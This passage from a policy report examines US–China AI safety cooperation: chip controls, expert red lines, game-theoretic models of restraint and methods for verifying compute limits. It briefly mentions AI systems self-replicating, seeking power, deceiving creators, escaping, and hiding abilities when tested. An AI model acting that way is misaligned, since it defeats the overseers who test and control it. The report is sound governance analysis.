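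A weaker version of the claim fits the dates better. The only long gap in official talks included the 2025 trade war, and the new dialogue followed a truce and the easing of restrictions on H200 sales. At Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials used part of the meeting to object to American restrictions. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* predicted that the chip dispute would affect the AI exchange planned for November 2026, which neither government has announced. But a change of US president also contributed to the 2025 gap, and the lack of an announcement about November is only weak evidence that the chip dispute has affected the exchange.

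The table also cannot show what the two governments would have agreed to without the controls. They have agreed on a statement on nuclear weapons and an undefined incident channel, neither of which requires them to share much technical information. Joint testing of unreleased models would require far more trust, and the two countries have never tried it.

### Do controls help to get an agreement?

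Supporters of the controls argue that China has more reason to bargain if the United States holds something it wants. The two countries did bargain over restrictions in their 2025 truce, and each suspended some of its own. However, they traded chip rules and minerals for tariffs, other controls and market access, and there is no public evidence that Washington has offered chips in return for a promise on AI safety. The small number of H200 orders suggests that such an offer might be worth less than American officials once assumed, at least for older chips. If Chinese companies learn to manage with domestic chips, it will be worth even less. China also has leverage through its hold on minerals, so a one-sided bargain is unlikely.

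A second argument for controls follows from Dario Amodei's point that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If the controls lengthen that lead, American laboratories can spend more time on testing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In that statement, he did not mention using the lead to slow down. The United States was already ahead when it promised in its AI Action Plan to speed up, and neither the rule nor the White House accord requires companies to spend any of the extra time on safety. The argument works only if someone commits to using the time that way, preferably while the United States is still ahead.

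It is too early to judge the November rule by this standard. Data centres can serve their existing Chinese customers until February, and a model trained on chips rented in the autumn could come out well after that. China's incentives may also change in the opposite way to what American officials want, because a country that has fallen further behind has more to lose from a freeze on development. Xi could still accept incident reporting, since it would leave Chinese companies free to catch up.

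## What expert dialogues and document studies find in common

Researchers have also looked for common ground by comparing official documents and by meeting to write joint statements. Most of this work covers the United States and China. Britain has hosted meetings and sent participants, but the studies contain little about its position.

### Comparing the documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, read in their original languages. They include laws, regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The paper leaves out international declarations in order to examine what each country tells people at home.

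The researchers read the documents line by line and labelled the 430 passages that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI. They rated the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that nearly all the passages agreed, "moderate" that they agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" that the two countries mostly understood or stressed the topic differently. Two researchers rated each topic separately and discussed any disagreement. They did not calculate how often their ratings agreed, so another team might have rated some topics differently.

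| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions; models nobody can explain | Testing models; simulated attacks; outside audits; registration or licensing; watermarks |
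| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data or computing power; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is on topics that have little to do with catastrophe. Any bank that buys a chatbot wants it to be reliable.

On dangerous capabilities, China and the United States sometimes used similar words for different things. A Chinese standards committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed the mention from a later draft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under Biden's executive order, the question was how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A Chinese and an American official could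 therefore agree to test for chemical risks, and the first would check whether a model refuses a banned subject while the second checked whether it makes a weapon easier to build. Siddiqui and colleagues also found some concern in the Chinese documents about models copying themselves or evading human control, but much more in the American ones.

The documents were collected in April 2024, and the American ones have since become outdated. Nine documents from the federal executive supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most important of them was Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has revoked. The moderate rating for registration relied on that order's reporting rules, so it is probably too high now. The rating for dangerous capabilities may be too low, because China has since made preventing loss of control a principle of its safety framework, and Trump's AI plan maintained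 the federal interest in testing whether models could help people make weapons.

### Which research would help a rival least

A shared concern does not mean that two rivals can safely work on it together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined what could go wrong. They considered four dangers:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
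- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

Safety research can easily make AI more capable. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and more useful.

The researchers applied these four tests to verification, written protocols, shared infrastructure and model evaluation. They judged the first two easier for rivals to cooperate on. Verifying a claim only confirms what the other side has already stated. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model does not explain how to train a better one. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its hardware or security, and a partner could build a secret weakness into the checking tool.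 Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are low-risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The researchers include among these protocols a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report and to whom, both of which the US–China incident channel still lacks.

Evaluation is harder to share. Testers need techniques that bring out a model's full ability to find the worst it can do, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve a product. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their systems. Tests of hacking ability can also reveal what a government knows about its own defences. Joint tests for bias or false statements would be safer, but governments would learn less from them about the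 dangers that worry them most.

These are expert judgements, not measurements. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the study mainly shows what Western researchers think a government could risk. It also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so a topic could pass all four tests and still be of little use.

Academics already cooperate more than their governments do. According to the same paper, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

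### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the best-known Track II talks on extreme risks. Scientists and governance experts, mainly from China, North America and Britain, met at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, helped convene the first meeting.

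Participants at Ditchley proposed immediately shutting down any AI system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records.

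The Beijing meeting named the lines. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describe them. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
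- carry out cyberattacks;
- deceive its creators.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The governments at Bletchley had used the word "catastrophic" but not "existential". The signatories in Beijing included Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance.

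The rule on self-improvement allows more than it seems to. A company whose models help build their successors could argue that it had complied as long as its staff formally approved each stage, even if they understood little of the work. To make the rule workable, governments would need to decide how much staff must understand before their approval counts.

Later statements dealt more with how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, called for governments to make emergency agreements that include incident reporting, for developers to provide stronger assurance that their systems are safe, and for research on verification. In Shanghai, the participants proposed red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the checks. IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026 but does not seem to have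 published a statement from it.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has brought together a larger group with a more modest aim. In 2025, more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the list after a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei took part alongside employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The listed contributors also include people from AISI and CAICT, but nobody from CAISI.

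The organisers sent participants a draft based partly on the International AI Safety Report and revised it over several rounds of comments. Participants did not vote, so the document does not show how many of them supported each item, or how strongly.

Five ideas recur across its policy areas: agreed thresholds for risk, secure facilities for outside testers, better safety practices within organisations, shared incident reporting, and hardware that could help a company or a state prove it was keeping a commitment. On biological weapons, the contributors recommend studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders. They also want ways to measure how far companies have automated AI research, and to notify outside authorities of internal systems that cross a regulatory threshold. These measures are far weaker than the Beijing red line, since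 a government could measure self-improvement and still allow it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that safety is often an "area of mutual interest" even for competitors, citing the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison is a little generous, because both aircraft makers answer to regulators who can ground their planes. Bengio and colleagues also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More joint research would not provide those incentives.

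### What scholars proposed for the government talks

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that these talks helped prepare the 2024 Geneva meeting and led to a 2026 Brookings report on the risks from non-state groups. They want the new government dialogue to look for ways to stop AI from helping such groups with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They also cite an evaluation that found Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help with biological weapons.

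Chinese scholars had similar worries but put more weight on nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), which Tsinghua published on the day Trump arrived in Beijing, Sun Chenghao suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to join the Lima principle of human control. Britain could easily accept, because it made a similar promise with France and the United States in 2022. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that experts go through a nuclear decision step by step and look for limits that both sides could accept. Outside the military, he lists loss of control, biosecurity and terrorist use of AI as shared problems, and recommends a common way of grading risks.

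*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses Scott Bessent's statement in May that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan scholars thought this moved attention from military rivalry to a threat that both governments could acknowledge. They also noted that Bessent wanted to spread American values along with American practices, and they regarded chip sales as the clearest test of each side's sincerity. China and the United States could therefore agree to keep AI models from non-state actors without settling the issue of chip sales.

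Supporters in each country also have to justify the talks at home. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former American officials saying that the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose less.

Some experts object to the forum itself. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that bilateral and regional deals have weakened international cooperation, and proposes that the UN's scientific panel take a guiding role. On this view, the Manchester Compact could also weaken cooperation, because most countries do not belong to the G20.

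### What surveys add

Surveys reveal more about attitudes to AI in general than about attitudes to frontier models or treaties. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked about 23,700 adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States and fewer than half in Britain. People can like AI products and still want strict rules, so the gap does not show that the Chinese public would oppose an agreement. Online panels in China also tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

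*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom. Across all 47 countries, 70% thought AI needed regulation, and most wanted international laws. The question covered AI of every kind, from hiring software to chatbots.

The UN collected over 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put help for developing countries first, while most other groups put safety first. Contributors chose to take part, so the submissions are a poor guide to public opinion, but they suggest that agreement among experts and campaigners may overstate how much governments care about safety. There is also little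 comparable data on specialists. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* still recommended a survey of American and Chinese AI experts as a simple next step.

### Ranking the topics

The table ranks five possible topics by how widely these sources support them. The order is a rough judgement, since the sources covered different questions.

| Topic | Siddiqui and colleagues | Bucknall and colleagues | IDAIS | Bengio and colleagues | Sun Chenghao |
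|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing methods | Moderate overlap | Suitable for less sensitive abilities | Supports | Support | Supports shared risk assessment |
| 2. Biological misuse | Moderate overlap | Tests could expose secrets | Red line on weapons | Support | Supports |
| 3. Incident notification | No separate category | Suitable | Supports | Support | Does not mention |
| 4. Limits on self-improving AI | Concern mostly American | Some safety techniques could be shared | Red line | Support measurement | Mentions loss of control only |
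| 5. Human control of weapons | No separate category | Cite the Lima agreement | No separate red line | Not a priority area | Main proposal |

Written agreements between the US and Chinese governments almost reverse this order. The two governments have agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, which ranks last here, but have no joint text on testing methods or biological misuse. One reason is that most of these experts study civilian AI and leave weapons to others. Another is that shared testing requires exchanging technical information, while a promise about nuclear launches does not. Incident notification is the only topic with both broad expert support and an official agreement.

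The five columns represent fewer than five independent opinions. Eight of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Saad Siddiqui co-wrote both document studies and works for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the IDAIS meetings. The Singapore contributors also cite Bucknall's paper for their idea of mutual interest. Meetings about extreme risks mainly attract people who already believe in them. Experts who think those risks are exaggerated, or that any cooperation with China is a mistake, are unlikely to appear in the table.

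Participants are not equally free to speak. Many of the Chinese experts work for state universities or institutes and could damage their careers by criticising official policy in public. Their statements may therefore reveal more about what Beijing will tolerate than about what they believe, which is still useful to a foreign negotiator. Employees of American companies have secrets and commercial interests to protect. Governments also write official documents with an audience in mind, and may name a risk to look responsible without planning to do anything about it.

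### Do governments listen to experts?

The strongest evidence that the dialogues influenced policy comes from China. In March 2024, the scientists in Beijing presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers. Six months later, China's first safety framework included warnings that closely resemble the red lines on replication and power. But the officials who wrote it could have taken these ideas from published research, and the framework was only guidance.

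The claim that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks prepared the Geneva meeting is plausible but harder to assess. Biden and Xi had already agreed that their governments should talk, and Geneva produced no joint statement. The incident channel came two years after the scientists in Venice called for incident reporting, but soon after the attack on Hugging Face.

Unofficial talks may be most useful for details that officials have not worked out. In the Tsinghua podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (CISS, 2026), scholars and an Alibaba researcher discussed the need for shared terminology. Expert meetings also bring in company employees. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that the alert system will work. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance have already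 worked on the same document in Singapore, and people in jobs like theirs would probably be the first to know if an AI agent escaped.

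## Whether an agreement could be kept and checked

The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called for research on verification, or ways for one country to check that another is keeping an agreement. Rivals need verification because each can gain by breaking a promise that the other keeps. In a simple game between two rivals, whether an agreement holds depends heavily on how quickly each can detect the other's cheating.

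### A game between two governments

Suppose the United States and China agree to hold back frontier AI. In each period, say three months, each government either restrains its developers or lets them race. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

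If the two governments play only once, each does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by holding back together. Li Yan sees the AI race as this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can change the result. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. Suppose each side restrains until it catches the other racing, and then races for good. Lasting restraint is worth

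3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A cheater caught after one period gets 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good if 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

A cheater who is caught after four periods collects 5 four times. The same steps then give 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ⁴, so δ⁴ must be at least 0.5 and δ at least 0.84. Whatever the delay, a government must value a payoff at the time of discovery at least half as much as the same payoff today. Real inspections would catch cheats partly by luck. If the chance of discovery in each period is q, the condition is δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q), so a one-in-four chance requires δ to be at least 0.8.

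A government that isn't short-sighted may still have a low δ, because its leaders expect to leave office soon or believe that a year's lead in AI would settle the contest permanently. A patient government may still race, because racing is the best response to a rival that is already racing.

### Adding the cost of an accident

Racing can also cause an accident that harms both countries. Let c be each country's expected loss from such an accident, and assume for now that it is the same whether one country races or both do. A country that cheats alone then gets 5 − c. If c is greater than 2, this is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so neither government wants to cheat while the other keeps the agreement.

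But neither government wants to be the only one holding back. If the other side races, a government gets 1 − c by racing too and −c by holding back. Each therefore prefers restraint only if it expects the other to hold back as well. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains that players in a stag hunt defect only out of fear, whereas greed is also a motive in a prisoner's dilemma.

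The higher c is, the less trust is required. If a government expects the other side to show restraint with probability p, it does better to show restraint too when p ≥ 1 / (c − 1). When c is 3, it must be at least 50% sure that its rival will show restraint, and when c is 5, only 25% sure. Inspectors in this game would mainly reassure two governments that both want to comply, which is easier than deterring two that want to cheat.

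The result depends on how the risks combine. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyses a similar game in which each player decides whether to start an AI that improves itself. If each racer adds a separate risk and that risk is large enough, racing is a mistake whatever the rival does, and nobody needs a treaty. If the second racer adds no risk, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best to hold back only if the other does too. The paper suggests that the real situation is probably somewhere between these cases.

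### Which numbers people disagree about

Much of the policy debate is about how large these payoffs are. Trump's dismissal of warnings about human survival implies that the harm from an accident would be close to zero. AISI's letter to Burnham and the scientists' red lines imply that it would be much greater. If American officials expect almost no harm and Chinese officials expect much more, the United States still has a reason to cheat, and the agreement has to be strict enough to deter it.

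Others disagree about the payoff from getting ahead alone, set here at 5. If it were 10, the weight a country must place on future payoffs would rise from 0.5 to 0.78 with detection after one period, and from 0.84 to 0.94 with detection after four. Dario Amodei's view that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead concerns the payoff from restraint while the rival races, set here at 0. A country with a comfortable lead might, for a while, lose little by holding back.

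Some supporters of faster development would dispute the game's payoffs, because they think mutual racing is better than mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this kind. Before counting the risk of an accident that wiped out a player's gains, two players who always developed unsafely could expect a total of 68 each, compared with 59 each for two who always developed safely. That risk therefore has to exceed about 13% before mutual racing leaves both players worse off than mutual restraint.

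The model also treats each country as one decision-maker, but a company can break an agreement without its government knowing. OpenAI's agents might have done so in July 2026 if an agreement had existed. The model assumes that both sides know how much harm an accident would do, which nobody does, and it leaves out third countries. A state outside the agreement could buy chips or rent them to a cheater. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers the case where a state that had been far behind starts building a competitive data centre. It recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of such a site has taken.

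### Methods of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two checks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared computing is what the country claims and follows the rules, and that the country has not left any large-scale computing out of its declaration. A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker. The second is harder in one respect, because it means proving that no undeclared large-scale computing exists.

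| Method | What it can detect | Secrets it exposes | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Missing or diverted chips | Purchases and total computing power | Partly; there is no international register |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Location, size and, from power records, patterns of use | Yes for large sites; power records need local cooperation |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips and tampering | Layout, equipment and security measures | Yes, but not continuously |
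| Reports from chips or attached devices | What the chips are computing | Possibly models, data and code | Some components; not yet secure against a determined state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Whatever the staff know | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | The target's secrets, and the spies' own methods if they share evidence | Yes |

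AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. Of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Counting at the factory will also become less effective as China makes more of its own chips, unless China admits inspectors to its factories.

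Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tried to hide them.

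On-site inspectors can count chips and look for tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers such visits possible now but labour-intensive. Remote video inspection can replace some of them, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes it as relatively well established and intrusive only during setup. The inspectors could work for the states themselves or for an international body. Uppsala University (2026) found that in past treaties states most often inspected each other, and less often used a new or existing international body. Baker and colleagues expect a third party to win trust more easily, but to take longer to set up and to lack the intelligence resources of a large state.

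None of these methods shows what a chip is computing. Some chips already have security features that could help. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing runs a program on encrypted data without showing the data to either party. But these features protect against ordinary hackers better than against a government that can pressure the chip's designer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither Beijing nor Washington could be sure what the other country's chips were reporting.

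They see more promise in simpler devices placed beside the chips, which both countries could inspect. The system would work roughly like this:

1. A device records a fingerprint of the data passing through the network, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and passes on only the fingerprint.
2. The developer later takes the data and code to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together.
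3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprint and test it against the agreed rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Researchers are working on parts of this system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines using the electric current a chip draws to check what its owner says it is doing. The measurements came from an Nvidia H200 in a research setting, so the method is a long way from monitoring a large data centre run by people who want to hide what they are doing.

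Staff may be the best source of information in the meantime. Baker and colleagues report that OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. A secret project of similar size would need many people to keep quiet. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and it might treat anyone who talked to foreign inspectors as a spy. If AI did more of the research, inspectors would also have fewer people to interview.

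Intelligence agencies already watch rival countries' technology programmes without needing permission. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could give a government reliable, continuing knowledge of every computation in a rival's data centres, but spying can show that a declaration is incomplete. An agency may still keep its evidence secret to protect a source, in which case other members of the agreement have to take its word.

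### A large training run and a small one

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would be five times California's legal threshold. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds, so one chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The run therefore needs

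(5 × 10²⁶) / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 160,000 chips

A training run on about 160,000 chips draws roughly 225 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the servers and cooling. Satellites should easily find a site of that size. They would probably miss a run a hundred times smaller, which needs only about 1,600 chips and 2 megawatts.

A cheater can also use fewer chips for longer. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about four years for the large run and two weeks for the small one. A ban on the large run would therefore be fairly easy to check today, while checking a ban on the small one would depend on chip records and people.

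Published proposals set limits on both sides of that line. Koopmanschap and Barten list four, with bans that start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The strictest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. A developer with about 320 H100s could exceed its limit in 90 days, so the draft relies on tracking chips and would monitor groups as small as 16 H100s.

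### Why a fixed threshold wears out

A limit on computation weakens as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less of it. The table shows the effect on the large run if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The real rate is uncertain and varies by task.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | H100-class chips for 90 days | Power |
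|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 53,000 | 75 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 18,000 | 25 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 8 MW |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 3 MW |

At this rate, before the end of the second year, a developer could match the original model while staying below California's threshold. By the end of the third, it could do so without building a site that satellites reliably find. More efficient chips would shorten both times.

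Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would have to monitor many more data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Most of the additional ones would be doing harmless work.

Open-weight models also weaken the threshold, because anyone who downloads one gets the expensive part of the training for free and pays only for changes. AISI found that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only months, so even if everyone obeyed a limit on new training, models with recent abilities would still be available. The draft treaty separately limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, which about 32 H100s, or four standard servers, could reach in 90 days.

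One response is to restrict research that improves algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check such a ban, which would still let companies run their existing models for customers. A research idea doesn't require a large, visible facility, but cheating is harder because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can currently advance the frontier. Automated AI research would remove the need for those people.

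Even a complete pause may hold for only a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop developing more capable AI while their stock of chips keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater can catch up. In Gan's example, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need less than six months. Deterring cheating therefore requires more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

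The dates depend on assumed values, including computing power that doubles every six months and a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism applies more generally, and it gives negotiators a reason to limit the growth of computing power during a pause as well as its use. On thresholds, Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that any agreement can keep a given ability out of reach forever, and they see verification as a way to gain time for building defences.

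### How much checking each agreement needs

An agreement to report serious incidents would need the least checking. Neither government would give up any capability, so one that kept its promise would be hardly worse off if the other stayed silent. Routine test calls would show whether anyone answers, and victims, journalists and security researchers would expose some of the incidents that a government concealed. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November 2026 that the US–China incident channel was not yet operational.

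Shared testing also requires each side to know that the model it tested is the one the company uses, since a developer could submit a weaker version. A fingerprint of the model would confirm that they are the same, but would not reveal whether the model had recognised the test and hidden its abilities. The companies want to protect their models, and the testers want to keep their questions secret. AISI has tried using confidential computing to protect both, working with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. However, the three were on friendly terms and had no reason to attack the equipment.

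Checking a limit on training requires almost every method in the table, because the parties must account for all their large groups of chips and know what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

A limit on self-improvement would be even harder to check, because the same model on the same chips may both write software for a bank and design its own successor. Inspectors would have to see how a company uses AI internally and how much its staff still decide. Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators with employee-level access would provide some of this information. China has no equivalent, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Chinese regulators can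 inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules do not give an outside evaluator a continuing role during development. The American and Chinese governments would also each have to admit evaluators whom the other trusts, which is a much larger step than admitting evaluators for domestic oversight.

Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, because armed forces will not let an opponent inspect equipment that is mobile and secret. The promise that Bessent described in Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would therefore be among the hardest to verify, although it sounds simpler than a limit on AI training.

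### Could the checks be ready in time?

The main reason for optimism is that the methods of checking overlap. A secret training project would have to escape detection through chip records, satellites and inspections, and its own employees would have to keep quiet, so no single check has to be perfect. Where a technical method is not ready, more visits by inspectors can often replace it. Harack and colleagues reached their five-year estimate under deliberately difficult assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. They think governments could design and install the devices beside the chips after as little as several months of focused work. Enforcing export controls also gives American officials practice, since they already need to know where chips go and who rents them.

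Work on that scale has hardly started. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main types of monitoring hardware, and expected a further $2–10 million in 2025 for a wider range of devices. If governments began a serious programme now and finished it in five years, the large run in the example would by then need fewer than 700 chips at the assumed rate of progress. The system might be ready to monitor large data centres just as the dangerous work moved to small ones. It would still be useful for monitoring new frontier models, which would probably still need large sites.

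Political objections may matter more than technical ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes substantial political will, which neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown. Inspections could also expose a data centre to sabotage. Some American critics expect China to act in bad faith however good the verification equipment is. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not.

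That argument is strong against an agreement that relies on each government to police its own companies, but inspections would weaken it, because the Party would then have to hide the cheating from foreigners as well as permit it. Besides detecting cheating, a country would need to be able to respond to it. In the game, restraint holds only because the injured side starts racing again, and a country that had closed its laboratories or lost its best researchers might be unable to do so quickly.

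Before negotiating any limit, governments could learn a good deal about whether it could be checked. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which one team tries to evade the checks. Britain and the United States could hold the first exercise, with one side hiding a few thousand chips and the other trying to find them.

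## What earlier agreements between rivals show

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for almost five years about how to check a ban on nuclear tests. They signed a treaty in 1963 only after leaving out the tests that would have needed inspectors. That treaty is the best precedent for Burnham's hope of brokering a Manchester Compact between stronger powers. Other precedents offer evidence on whether rivals answer a hotline in a crisis, whether a ban can work without inspections, and whether simple rules of conduct prevent accidents.

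### What Britain did for the 1963 test ban

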